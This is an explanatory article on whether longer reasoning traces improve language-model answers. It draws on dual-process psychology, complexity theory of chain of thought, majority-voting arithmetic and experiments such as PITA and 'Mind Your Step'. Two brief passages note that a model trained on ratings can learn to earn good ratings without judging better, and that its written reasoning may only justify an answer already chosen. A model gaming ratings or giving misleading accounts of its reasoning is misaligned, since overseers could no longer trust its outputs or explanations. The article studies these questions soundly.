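# System 1 and System 2 thinking in language models: do more reasoning tokens give better judgements?

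## Fast and slow thinking in people and in language models

Psychologists use the names System 1 and System 2 for two kinds of human thought. System 1 is fast, automatic and intuitive, as when someone recognises a face. System 2 is slow, effortful and deliberate, as when someone multiplies two large numbers on paper. AI researchers have borrowed the terms for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They compare a model that answers at once to System 1, and a model that first writes out a long stretch of reasoning to System 2. People who use the terms this way often assume that the slow kind of thinking gives better answers, but psychologists have argued for decades about whether that holds for humans.

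### The theory in psychology

The idea is much older than the labels. In *Dual process theories*, the British psychologist Jonathan Evans finds it in ancient Greek philosophy and in Freud, and thinks no modern author can count as its original source. In the study of reasoning, it goes back to a 1975 paper by Evans and Peter Wason about a puzzle with four cards, which Evans (2008) describes in *Dual-Processing Accounts of Reasoning, Judgment, and Social Cognition*. The cards show A, D, 3 and 7, and the rule is that any card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to find out whether the rule is true. The right choice is A and 7, because only a card with an A and without a 3 can break the rule. Most people choose A and 3, or A alone.

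Wason and Evans found that people were drawn to the cards that the rule mentioned. The participants showed no awareness of this and explained their choices as attempts to prove the rule true or false. Wason and Evans concluded that an unconscious process had made the choice and that conscious reasoning had only rationalised it. *Do people reason on the Wason selection task*, a later analysis of eye movements, gives slow thought a larger role. People looked for about equally long at the cards that the rule favoured, but how often they selected them depended strongly on the logic of the task.

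Keith Stanovich introduced the terms System 1 and System 2 in 1999, when he gathered about a dozen such theories into one table. He and Richard West used the terms again in a 2000 article, and Daniel Kahneman popularized them in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). In the best-known version, System 1 produces an answer from habit and association. System 2 usually accepts that answer with little checking, because checking takes effort, but occasionally it intervenes, suppresses the first answer and works out another. Evans calls theories of this type "default-interventionist" to distinguish them from theories in which both processes run in parallel from the start and compete.

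The standard example is a problem about a bat and a ball. Together they cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. What does the ball cost? Most people think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs *x* dollars, the bat costs *x* + 1.00, so 2*x* + 1.00 = 1.10 and *x* = 0.05, or 5 cents. In a passage quoted in the blog post *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited*, Kahneman and Shane Frederick say people make the error because $1.10 splits naturally into a dollar and 10 cents, and 10 cents is about the right price for a ball.

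Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, put this problem and two similar ones into a short test and gave it to 3,428 people, most of them American undergraduates. A third of them solved none of the problems and 17% solved all three. Even at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where scores were highest, fewer than half solved all three. Frederick had several reasons to think that the wrong answer comes to mind first. Some people who answered correctly had crossed out "10 cents" in the margin, but nobody had crossed out "5 cents" in favour of 10. People who answered 10 cents also thought the problem was easier. They guessed that 92% of people would solve it, while those who answered correctly guessed 62%. People also did far better on a similar problem about a banana and a bagel, whose prices don't bring a quick answer to mind.

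Experiments with syllogisms support the same picture. Participants must judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises, regardless of whether it is true. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, give this example: no addictive things are inexpensive; some cigarettes are inexpensive; therefore some addictive things are not cigarettes. The argument is invalid, but 71% of participants accepted it. Only 10% accepted an argument of the same form that concluded that some millionaires are not rich. When people reason under a tight deadline or while holding something in memory, their logical accuracy falls and their beliefs influence their answers more. Evans and Stanovich point out that if the task had merely become harder, people should have guessed at random more often, which would have weakened the influence of both logic and belief.

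### Objections and a revised theory

Critics of the theory object that its definitions of the two processes are vague, that a single process could explain the data, and that differences in thinking style form a continuum. The objection most relevant to AI is that the features attributed to each system do not reliably occur together. Theorists describe System 1 as fast, unconscious, associative and prone to bias, and System 2 as slow, conscious, rule-based and correct. Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer point out that six independent pairs of features allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations, of which a strict two-system theory permits only two.

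Evans and Stanovich concede much of this. Both had already stopped using the terms System 1 and System 2, because the terms imply that the brain has exactly two systems, whereas System 1 covers many different automatic processes. They instead use the terms Type 1 and Type 2 processing. In their definition, Type 2 processing needs working memory, the small store that holds information while a person uses it, and lets people reason about hypothetical situations without confusing them with the real one. Type 1 processing is autonomous and does not need working memory. Every other feature on the lists, including speed, is typical but not required.

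Two clarifications from Evans and Stanovich matter when the labels are applied to language models. They call it a fallacy that intuition causes all errors and that deliberation always leads to correct answers. Intuition serves people well where practice has taught them useful cues and nobody is manipulating those cues, and it serves them badly elsewhere. They also distinguish types of processing from modes. A person can work through a problem with any degree of care, and all of that variation lies within Type 2. *Only One?* (2013), a reply from their critics, argues that their theory ends up looking much like the single-process account they reject.

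A different objection came from experiments on people who get such problems right. If the usual account is correct, these people should think of 10 cents first and then correct themselves. Researchers test this by asking for one answer immediately, under a deadline and often during a memory task, and a second with unlimited time. *The Smart System 1* (Bago and De Neys, 2019) questioned the usual account after seven studies of the bat-and-ball problem. The magazine *The Psychologist* reported work by the same pair in which slow thought corrected a wrong first answer about 10% of the time, while the first answer was already logical about 30% of the time. *The smart intuitor* (Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys) found that cognitive ability correlated more strongly with correct intuitions (r = 0.44) than with the tendency to correct wrong ones (r = 0.22), which suggests that able reasoners mostly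 have better intuitions.

*Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) brings these results together. It cites a large study in which preventing deliberation lowered accuracy on classic bias problems only from 62% to 52%. It also identifies a logical gap in the usual account, which doesn't explain what activates System 2. System 2 is supposed to step in when its answer conflicts with System 1's, but it has no answer until it has started working.

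De Neys's solution is to put both answers in System 1. Years of schooling can make a logical response automatic, so "10 cents" and "5 cents" may both occur to a person as intuitions, with strengths *I*₁ and *I*₂ between 0 and 1. System 1 also tracks uncertainty, for which he suggests the formula *U* = 1 − |*I*₁ − *I*₂|. Strengths of 0.9 and 0.2 give an uncertainty of 0.3, and the person gives the stronger answer without deliberating. Strengths of 0.9 and 0.8 give an uncertainty of 0.9. Deliberation begins once *U* passes a threshold and continues until *U* falls back below it. During deliberation a person may suppress an intuition or calculate a new answer, but may also look for arguments in favour of the wrong one. Deliberation can also raise the uncertainty, which prolongs the deliberation.

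The revision has weak points, some of which De Neys names himself. No experiment can guarantee that people did not deliberate a little before their first answer, because the theory does not specify in seconds where intuition ends and deliberation begins. Low, Butterfill and Michael (2023), in *A view from mindreading on fast-and-slow thinking*, reply that research on how people work out what others think shows responses that belong to only one of the two processes. Everyone agrees that deliberation helps in some cases, but it helps less often than one would expect from the bat-and-ball story.

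### How a language model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units that are often a word or part of one. It uses a neural network, a large mathematical function whose numerical settings, or weights, stay fixed after training. The network takes in all the tokens so far and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A simple routine picks one of the likelier tokens and adds it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. Each run sends the text through the same series of layers, whether the next token is a comma or the solution to an equation. Companies usually charge by the token for using their models, so a longer response costs more.

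A direct answer has no written steps before it. Asked about the bat and ball, the model just writes "5 cents" or "10 cents". A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that the model writes before its answer. Here it might set up the equation, subtract a dollar from both sides, halve what remains and then state a price. In *A Survey of Test-Time Compute*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2025) credit the technique to Jason Wei and his colleagues, who in 2022 got ordinary models to write such steps by showing them worked examples in the prompt.

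A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought without being prompted to, because its developers trained it to do so. They usually use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to rewarded answers. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first widely known reasoning model. The full chain of thought for one question is called the reasoning trace, which the provider may hide from the user or show only in summary. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *From System 1 to System 2* that the traces of o1 and its successor o3 contain phrases such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", after which the model checks a step or tries another approach.

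Many services let the user adjust how much the model reasons by choosing a reasoning effort, such as low, medium or high. A reasoning budget is stricter and limits the number of tokens in the trace. Test-time compute is all the computation used to answer a question, as opposed to the computation used to train the model.

### How the labels reached AI

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern neural-network research, did much to popularise the comparison. In December 2019 he gave a lecture titled "From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning" at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He argued that neural networks had become good at perception and other things people do intuitively, and that the field should next aim for the deliberate, step-by-step thought people use in unfamiliar situations. He had new designs and training methods in mind. The "System 2" label later came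 to mean letting an existing kind of network write more text before answering, which he had not proposed.

By 2025, researchers were organising whole surveys of the field around this comparison. Li and colleagues class ordinary language models such as GPT-4o as System 1, and o1, o3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 as System 2. Ji and colleagues instead class older networks that show no intermediate steps as System 1. They call an ordinary model writing a chain of thought "weak" System 2, because one early error can spoil all the steps after it. Strong System 2 requires further methods that let a model explore alternatives and go back. An ordinary model that writes out its steps is therefore System 1 in one survey and System 2 in the other, which suggests that the labels describe a loose family of techniques.

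Both surveys are optimistic about slow thinking. Li and colleagues write that System 2 leads to "more accurate and rational decisions" in people and that reasoning models share this advantage. Ji and colleagues state as a general rule that more computation at the time of answering improves performance. The claim about people is close to what Evans and Stanovich had called a fallacy twelve years earlier. The rule about models could still be true even if the claim about people is wrong, but psychology supports it less than the surveys imply.

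### Where the analogy holds and where it breaks

The comparison is partly apt. A direct answer is quick, takes little compute, and depends on patterns the network absorbed in training, much as an intuition depends on practice. A chain of thought is slow and sequential, and each step can build on the ones before. It also has a counterpart to working memory. De Neys illustrates human deliberation with 220 × 30, where one multiplies 22 by 3, holds the 66 in mind, and then counts two zeros to get 6,600. A model that writes "66" into its trace can read it back when it produces the next token.

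De Neys's revision of the theory also has a parallel in language models. A model trained on many versions of the bat-and-ball problem may give the right price directly, in which case a reasoning trace uses more tokens without improving accuracy. Researchers have since given models sets of such reflection tests.

But the mechanism is different. Evans and Stanovich hold that the two types of human processing engage distinct cognitive systems, while in a language model the same network with the same weights can write both the direct answer and the reasoning trace. "Slow" means more passes through that network. Each pass is equally automatic and takes about the same time, whether the model is in the middle of a long proof or completing a greeting. Some philosophers think that human deliberation is itself built from repeated cycles of intuitive processing, which would make the difference between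 people and models smaller. In Evans and Stanovich's terms, a change from low to high reasoning effort looks more like a change of mode than a change of type.

The usual account of human thinking also requires a monitor that detects when a first answer is doubtful. A language model can work without one. The user or the provider's software may set the amount of reasoning, or the model may follow patterns learned in training. The network generates "Wait" in a reasoning trace by the same procedure as the words around it. Training may well have made that word more likely after a mistake, so that some real checking occurs, but this does not require a separate monitor. Ordinary text generation also lacks De Neys's threshold, since a near tie between two candidate tokens does not by itself start a longer trace.

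Wason and Evans found that their participants sincerely gave reasons that had not driven their choices. A model's written reasoning could likewise be a justification for an answer it would have given anyway. Experimenters can test this by altering or removing parts of the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes.

### What "more reasoning" can mean

A longer trace is one way to use more tokens on a question. The model can also answer the same question many times, and then a program takes the most common answer (majority voting) or a second model picks the most promising one. Ji and colleagues add self-correction, in which a model revises its own draft, and tree search, in which it explores several continuations and abandons the weak ones. A model that works as an agent can also take more actions, such as running a program, reading the error message and trying again. These actions bring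 in outside information, which a longer trace cannot do, so a gain from them is weak evidence about the value of a longer trace.

Even for traces alone, researchers who ask whether more reasoning helps may be making any of these comparisons:

| Comparison | What the researcher does | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on or off | Compares answers with a trace to direct answers | The two sets may come from models with different training |
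| Larger or smaller budget | Gives one model more or less room, or changes its effort setting | A tight limit may cut the model off before it reaches an answer |
| Longer or shorter answers | Sorts responses by the length they happened to have | Hard questions tend to produce long traces |

Sorting responses by length can confuse the effect of length with that of difficulty. Suppose a model writes 500 tokens on each easy question and gets 95% right, but writes 5,000 on each hard question and gets 40% right. Longer traces then go with wrong answers, even though the extra tokens may have helped on every hard question. Without them, the model might have got only 10% of those questions right. To separate the two effects, researchers have to compare several responses to the same question or, better, set the length themselves. Comparing responses to the same question still leaves some doubt, because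 a model that goes wrong early may write more while attempting to correct the error.

The comparisons can also have different results for the same model without contradicting each other. Reasoning may produce much better answers than responding directly, with most of the gain coming in the first thousand tokens. Doubling the budget after that may then have no effect or make the answers worse.

### Checkable answers and judgements

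What counts as a "better" answer depends on the kind of question. A task is checkable if a fixed rule can mark its answer right or wrong, as with the price of the ball or a program that must pass a set of tests. Such tasks suit reasoning models particularly well because developers can reward correct answers automatically during training. Majority voting also works on them, since independent attempts can arrive at the same number.

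Judgements offer no such rule at the moment of answering. Some are made under uncertainty. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance is not wrong merely because it fails to happen, and only a long series of forecasts shows whether the stated probabilities were sound. Others are judgements of quality, such as which of two essays is better. Competent readers disagree about these, so researchers have to settle for measuring agreement with a panel of people. To train a model on judgements, developers often need a substitute for the truth, such as ratings from people or another model, and the model can learn to get good ratings without making better judgements.

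Moral questions make it especially hard to tell whether deliberation improves judgement. An influential theory attributed the choice to sacrifice one person to save five to slow deliberation, and the refusal to do so to intuition. But De Neys reports that people who choose the sacrifice after reflection have typically already chosen it in their first, hurried answer. Even if reflection had changed their minds, no answer key would show whether the change was an improvement.

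Many practical tasks mix both kinds. A program can pass all its tests and still be badly organised. A medical question may involve a diagnosis that can be checked and then a choice of treatment that depends on what the patient values.

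## What theory says extra tokens can add, and what they can spoil

Mathematical work on written reasoning deals almost entirely with checkable tasks, since a theorem about accuracy needs a definite right answer. Part of this work explains why a model that writes out steps can solve problems it couldn't solve by answering directly. The rest explains how a long chain of steps can go wrong, and when repeated attempts can make up for that.

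### Why written steps add computing power

Almost all large language models are transformers, neural networks in which every layer can draw on all the tokens so far. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and a one-word direct answer gets a single pass through them, however long the question is. In one pass, the network can do many computations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence. Each token the model writes allows more sequential steps, because it becomes input to a new pass that starts at the first layer. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) describes this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero.

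In a shell game with five cups in a row, a ball starts under cup 2. Someone swaps the cups in positions 2 and 4, then 1 and 3, 4 and 5, 5 and 1, 2 and 3, and finally 1 and 3. After each swap, the ball is at position 4, 4, 5, 1, 1 and 3. A model that writes these positions down one at a time has little to do in each pass, since it needs only the last position and the next swap. A model that answers directly must combine all the swaps in one pass. This is easy with six swaps but gets harder as the list grows, because the model's number of layers is fixed. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* tested transformers on a similar task, combining rearrangements of five objects. Without written steps, they mostly got about 20% right, no better than guessing among five numbers.

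Computer scientists describe such limits with complexity classes, which group problems by the resources needed to solve them. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve using simple logic gates, including one that outputs the majority value of its inputs. The number of gates may grow polynomially with the input length *n*, meaning no faster than a fixed power such as *n*² or *n*³, but the depth, which is the length of the longest path through the circuit, may not grow at all. The class P contains everything that an ordinary computer can solve in a polynomial number of steps. Most researchers believe that P is much larger than TC⁰, but nobody had proved it by August, when Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) surveyed the field in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*.

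Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's reach depends on the number of tokens it writes before answering:

| Tokens written before the answer | Rough number for *n* = 1,000 | Problems within reach |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | 10 | Little or nothing more |
| About *n* | 1,000 | Every task that a machine with a fixed set of internal states can do, such as following the ball |
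| Polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² | 1,000,000 | Exactly the problems in P |

The proof compares the transformer with a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape. A transformer that writes *t* tokens can simulate *t* steps of a Turing machine, and a Turing machine can simulate that transformer in roughly *t*² + *n*² steps. If *t* is polynomial in *n*, both step counts are polynomial, so transformers that write polynomially many tokens can solve exactly the problems in P.

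The transformer uses its own trace as the tape of the Turing machine it simulates. Each token records what the machine wrote and which way it moved. The transformer adds up the earlier moves to get the machine's current position, then finds the last time the machine was there and reads the symbol it wrote.

These theorems show what a transformer could do with the right weights, which training may never produce. The proof for the more powerful cases also assumes a slightly modified transformer. Merrill and Sabharwal think a polynomial number of passes through a large model is likely to be impractical.

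The limit on direct answers is also loose in practice, because it applies as inputs grow without end. In the shell game, a network could merge neighbouring swaps in pairs, then merge the results, and so on. A thousand swaps would take about ten rounds of merging and a million about twenty, so a network with dozens of layers could in principle follow any list of realistic length without writing out any steps. But nobody knows such a shortcut for the hardest problems in P.

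### How errors accumulate

In a sequential task, mistakes persist. If the model writes 5 instead of 4 after the first swap, it follows the wrong cup from then on, and only another mistake could bring it back to the ball.

Suppose that each step is right with probability *q*, independently of the others, and that the answer is right only if every step is. A chain of *n* steps then succeeds with probability *qⁿ*. With *q* = 0.99, the chance of success drops below one half at 69 steps and is about 37% at 100. Raising *q* to 0.999 increases the success rate at 100 steps to about 90%, so a small gain in reliability makes much longer chains usable.

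The formula leaves out checking. If a model with *q* = 0.99 notices and repairs half of its mistakes, each step in effect succeeds 99.5% of the time, and all 100 steps succeed about 61% of the time. If it repairs nine mistakes in ten, all 100 succeed about 90% of the time. But checks also use tokens, and a model can "correct" a step that was right. The effect of a longer trace therefore depends on whether the extra tokens divide the problem into easier parts, catch errors, or only add more chances for mistakes.

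### A model in which accuracy rises and then falls

In *When More is Less*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) put the benefit and the risk into one formula, using long sums as their example. A language model can work through the six additions in 1+2+3+4+5+6+7 in six steps of one addition each, or in two steps of three. Smaller steps are easier, but the model has to take more of them.

In their formula a step can fail in two ways. The model may pick out the wrong sub-problem, with probability σ, or it may solve the right sub-problem incorrectly, with probability *E*. The accuracy of a chain with *N* steps is

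*A*(*N*) = α[(1 − σ)(1 − *E*)]ᴺ

where α is a constant. In the simplest version σ = *T*/*C* and *E* = *T*/(*NM*). Here *T* is the number of additions in the whole task, *M* is the model's capability (roughly, how many additions it can manage in one step), and *C* represents the hardest task that it has learned to handle. Using more steps lowers *E*, because each step contains fewer additions, but it doesn't lower σ.

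With α = 1, *T* = 10, *M* = 20 and *C* = 1,000, the formula gives an accuracy of about 50% for one step, a peak of 56% for four, then 54% for ten, 37% for fifty and 22% for a hundred. Doubling the number of additions moves the peak to six steps, while doubling the model's capability instead moves it to two. When σ is small, the best number of steps is roughly √(*TC*/2)/*M*, so it grows with difficulty and shrinks with capability.

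Accuracy falls after the peak only because of σ. If σ were zero, accuracy in this example would keep climbing towards 61%. The formula has no separate term for error correction, because Wu and colleagues treat checking and backtracking as further ways of dividing up a task. It therefore fits chains whose mistakes go uncorrected better than traces in which a model revises its work. *N* counts steps, so a trace can gain tokens without moving along the curve.

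To test the formula, they trained small transformers with five to nine layers on sums, using a marker in the prompt to set how many additions went into each step. On sums with 24 additions, one network got 96% right with 5 steps but 68% with 24. They then applied reinforcement learning to a network trained on an equal mix of lengths, rewarding only correct answers, and it gradually shifted towards five-step solutions. Training could likewise push reasoning models towards a suitable length without anyone choosing it. Larger models showed a similar peak on competition mathematics, but their solutions differed in more than step size.

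Other theories predict a best length for different reasons. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) treats a question as a choice among many possible answers and a chain of thought as a series of smaller choices. If each smaller choice has too few options, reasoning makes the result worse. Above a critical number of options, there is a best number of steps, and the paper proves that adding more cannot improve the result. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) compares overly short chains to models that are too simple to capture the pattern in their data (underfitting), and likewise finds that harder problems need longer chains.

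*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) attributes the decline to the limited capacity of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer picks out relevant earlier tokens, rather than to the difficulty of the sub-problems. If attention is the bottleneck, making each step easier will not prevent the errors in a very long trace, but handing part of the work to an outside program might.

### What majority voting can repair

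Majority voting spends the extra tokens on separate attempts, so a slip in one attempt does not carry over to the next. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time. Five attempts produce a correct majority if three, four or five of them are right:

10(0.6)³(0.4)² + 5(0.6)⁴(0.4) + (0.6)⁵ ≈ 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 ≈ 0.68

Voting over five attempts would raise accuracy from 60% to about 68%, and voting over 25 would raise it to about 85%. But voting reinforces whichever answer the model gives most often, so if the model is right only 40% of the time, accuracy would fall to about 32% with five attempts and 15% with 25.

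The arithmetic assumes that the attempts are independent and that each has the same chance of being right. Attempts by one model often share a misconception, so these assumptions fail when the formula is applied to a whole test. For example, a model might be right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 30% of the time on the other half, an average of 60%. A majority vote over five attempts would be right about 99% of the time on the first half and 16% on the second, an average of 58%. Voting would make this model slightly worse, even though its single answers are right more often than not. Repeated sampling did raise o1's scores on competition mathematics, so its mistakes there were not all shared.

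When a question has many possible answers, the correct one can win the vote even if the model gives it only 40% of the time, as long as the wrong answers are scattered over many different numbers. On the bat-and-ball problem, the wrong answers would probably cluster on 10 cents, because that is the tempting mistake.

Voting also cannot replace sequential work. If every direct answer to a long shell game is a blind guess, a vote among a thousand of them is no better than one guess. *Let Me Think!* (2025) makes this argument about the problem of deciding whether two points in a network are connected, and concludes that one long chain can achieve as much as exponentially many short ones. Voting and sequential work can be combined, though. Wu and colleagues grouped a model's attempts by length, kept the three groups whose answers agreed most, and took a vote among those. On 100 graduate-level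 science questions, this beat an ordinary vote.

### Broad tasks and deep tasks

If traces help mainly by allowing sequential work, they should help most on problems that need many steps. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) found the opposite in an experiment with formal logic. They built PITA, a dataset of more than 23 million logical statements and their proofs, written in the proof-checking language Lean. The model has to decide whether each statement is true whatever its variables stand for. For example, "if *p*, then *p* or *q*" is always true, but "if *p*, then *q*" is not.

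They trained two versions of several open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families: a trace version that writes the proof and then the verdict, and a direct version that gives only the verdict. Both were trained only on statements with proofs of median length or shorter, and the test used statements with longer proofs. Both versions did well on new statements with proofs of the lengths seen in training.

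Tong and colleagues describe tasks by depth and breadth. Depth is the number of distinct stages in a proof, including dead ends the search explored before backtracking. Breadth is the number of different statements of a given size, counting those that differ only in variable names as one. The paper's title compares broad, shallow tasks to a boule (a round loaf) and narrow, deep ones to a baguette.

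The dataset has four parts. The broadest contains statements built with "and", "or" and "if–then", and another fairly broad one uses only "if–then". The narrowest amounts to checking whether an item appears in a list. The deepest uses the pigeonhole principle, which is that if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole must hold at least two. In the version used here, each pigeon may enter only certain holes, and proofs can become exponentially long.

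These are the average results for the largest Qwen models that they could train, with 32 billion weights for the first three parts and 7 billion for the last:

| Part of the dataset | Direct version correct | Trace version correct | Trace version gave no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All connectives (broad) | 79% | 88% | 2% |
| Only "if–then" (broad) | 35% | 76% | 2% |
| List membership (narrow) | 100% | 97% | 3% |
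| Pigeonhole (deep and narrow) | 83% | 37% | 49% |

The trace version did better than the direct version on both broad parts and worse on both narrow ones. The other model families showed the same reversal. The Kempner Institute's *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), a summary by Tong and Çakar for a general audience, reports that direct models led by up to 50 percentage points on long-chain tasks.

The size of the gaps can be misleading because the mix of true and false statements changed between training and test. In the "if–then" part, 99% of the training statements were true but only 14% of the test statements were, so a direct model that had learned to answer "true" would do badly. When Tong and colleagues gave true and false statements equal weight, the trace version's lead on this part shrank from about 42 points to between 8 and 11. On the pigeonhole part, the direct version stayed well ahead,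 with about 90% against at most 59% for the trace version.

They also tested whether the benefit on broad tasks came from learning from proofs rather than writing them. They trained a model on proofs, then trained one copy of it to answer directly and another to keep writing traces. The reversal remained, although each comparison used only a handful of runs.

Much of the loss on pigeonhole problems came from traces that never ended. In one case, a 7-billion-parameter model followed the correct proof for several thousand tokens, then labelled a stage 100 instead of 59 and kept writing until it reached its token limit. When a trace did reach a verdict, the verdict was correct about 72% of the time, still below the direct version but much closer to it. Correct verdicts could also come with flawed traces. In a check of 100 longer "if–then" statements, one model got 59 verdicts right, but only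 23 of those had a trace that was correct throughout.

To explain the reversal, Tong and colleagues analysed a one-layer transformer on a simpler task. They arranged symbols in *B* separate chains (breadth) of *D* symbols each (depth), and asked whether one symbol leads to another. The trace lists every other symbol in the second symbol's chain, and the answer is yes if the first symbol is in the list. This rule works equally well for short and long distances. The direct version instead learned patterns tied to the distances in its training, and its accuracy on longer distances fell roughly in proportion to 1/*B*² as the number of chains grew.

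Depth had the opposite effect, because the network averages over the whole trace, so one repeated symbol makes less difference as the list gets longer. To learn longer chains, the trace version needed a network whose width (the number of values it uses to represent each token) grew with the square of the chain's length, while the direct version needed a width that grew only in proportion to the length.

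This explains only part of the result, because the analysis assumes that the model has already written a perfect trace, and the large models often failed to finish theirs. Tong and colleagues therefore present the simple task as evidence that the reversal can occur outside their dataset, not as a full account of what went wrong inside it.

The result does not contradict the theorems about computing power. Checking whether an item is in a list needs no long sequence of steps, so a single pass can do it. The pigeonhole part contains about 51,000 statements, but they come from only 36 underlying conditions with the brackets moved, which does not affect whether a statement is true. A direct model may have recognised conditions from its training. A long proof shows that one method takes many steps, but a narrow set of problems may allow a shortcut.

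Tong and colleagues say that their results may not carry over to reasoning in ordinary language, to questions with more than two possible answers, or to test problems that are unfamiliar in ways other than length. Their models learned by imitating fixed, correct traces (supervised fine-tuning). Most current reasoning models use reinforcement learning to shape their own traces, which could teach a model to stop in time or look for a shorter route. For tasks that are both broad and deep, Tong and colleagues think that improving how models handle long traces may be more feasible than relying on direct answers.

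## Experiments borrowed from the psychology of reasoning

Psychologists have devised many problems on which people's first answer is usually wrong, and a smaller number on which people do worse when they think in words. Both kinds are useful for testing language models because researchers can compare the models' results with existing human results and draw on theories about what causes the errors.

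### Reflection tests and trick questions

In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) gave such problems to a series of OpenAI models, starting with GPT-1, and a later version added GPT-4. They used 150 new problems modelled on the three in Frederick's reflection test. A third had the structure of the bat-and-ball problem. Another third were like this one: if 7 people tailor 7 jackets in 7 hours, how long do 4 people need for 4 jackets? The answer is 7 hours, but 4 is tempting. The rest involved doubling. For example, if a colony of bats doubles daily and fills a cave after 60 days, it half-fills the cave after 59 days, not 30.

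They also used 50 semantic illusions, which are questions that contain a false assumption, such as "Where on their bodies do whales have their gills?" When a model missed the error, the researchers checked separately whether it knew the relevant fact, to avoid counting ignorance as carelessness. About 450 people answered a sample of the same questions.

These are the results on the reflection problems. "Intuitive" means the tempting wrong answer.

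| Who answered | Correct | Intuitive | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| The same model, told to use algebra | 28% | 29% | 43% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | about 95% | 0% | about 5% |
| The same model, told not to explain | 88% | 10% | 2% |

The smallest models mostly wrote nonsense. Larger models increasingly gave the tempting wrong answer instead, and davinci-003 gave it more often than people did. ChatGPT made this error much less often. The semantic illusions showed the same pattern. Davinci-003 gave the tempting wrong answer to 72% of them and people to 64%, while ChatGPT with GPT-4 answered 88% correctly.

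ChatGPT also wrote out its steps on most reflection problems, which earlier models had not done. To see whether the steps mattered, Hagendorff and colleagues told davinci-003 to use algebra. This cut its intuitive errors by 51 percentage points, but correct answers rose by only 23, because the model often set up or solved the algebra badly. When they prevented ChatGPT from writing steps, accuracy fell by 7 points with GPT-4 and did not change significantly with GPT-3.5.

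Hagendorff and colleagues concluded that the ChatGPT models had well-developed intuitions, but thought it likely that these models had seen many similar problems in training. Even a little exposure can raise accuracy sharply, as they found when they put solved examples into the prompt for davinci-003. Its accuracy rose from 2% to 92% on the jacket type after two examples, and from 12% to 92% on the doubling type after seven. The bat-and-ball type took 30 examples to go from 0% to 78%.

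Each type can be solved with a shortcut: repeating the duration in the question, subtracting one day from the total, or subtracting the price difference and halving the rest. A model can still apply a memorised method when new wording keeps it from reciting a memorised answer. The semantic illusions have no common formula, and ChatGPT answered them mostly without written steps, so its answers to them are better evidence of a general ability to notice traps.

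In De Neys's theory, people also acquire correct intuitions through practice, so exposure does not rule out intuition. It matters how far the skill extends to problems with a different structure, but a test built from three templates cannot measure this.

### Tasks on which deliberation harms people

Reflection tests are designed to favour slow thinking. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) instead tests models from 2024 on six tasks where psychologists have found that verbal thinking makes people do worse. It compares the models' direct answers with their answers after chain of thought.

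| Task | Likely reason that thinking harms people | Effect of chain of thought on models |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial grammar | The pattern is hard to put into words | Loss in most models |
| Recognising faces | Words describe faces poorly | Loss in all six models, one of them not significant |
| Rules with exceptions | People look for a simple rule | Much slower learning |
| Spotting a contradiction | Explaining it away makes it seem consistent | Large gains in some models, losses in others |
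| Tilting cups of water | Imagined movement works better than words | No significant change |
| Choosing an apartment | Too many facts to remember | Mostly gains |

In the artificial-grammar task, hidden rules generate strings of letters. The model is given 15 strings that follow the rules and must classify a new string as following them or not. Chain of thought lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 87.5% to 64.4%, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy fell by between 6 and 9 points for Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, but did not fall for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

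The paper's abstract gives a larger loss of 36.3 points, from comparing two different models. On a subset of 440 problems, GPT-4o got 94.0% with direct answers, while o1-preview, an early version of o1, got 57.7%. Liu and colleagues could not turn off o1-preview's reasoning, so the gap may partly reflect other differences between the models. GPT-4o also did better on this subset than on the full set. GPT-4o's loss of 23 points when only the prompt changed is stronger evidence.

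In the face task, the model must identify which of five pictures has a person shown earlier. All five faces fit the same description of traits such as hair, eyes and age, so a verbal description cannot tell them apart. With chain of thought, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 64.0% to 51.2%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 97.8% to 94.8%.

To test how models learn rules with exceptions, the researchers had them sort ten vehicles into two groups over up to 15 rounds, with feedback after each guess. One feature predicted the group for eight of the ten vehicles. Each vehicle also had a unique licence plate, so a model could remember which plate belonged to which group. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 rounds to learn the list when it answered directly and 12.5 with chain of thought. Its accuracy with chain of thought levelled off at eight out of ten, as expected if it kept applying the imperfect rule.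 When the prompt explicitly told models to match licence plates, chain of thought did as well as direct answers. The reasoning therefore did harm by steering the model to the wrong feature, not merely by being long.

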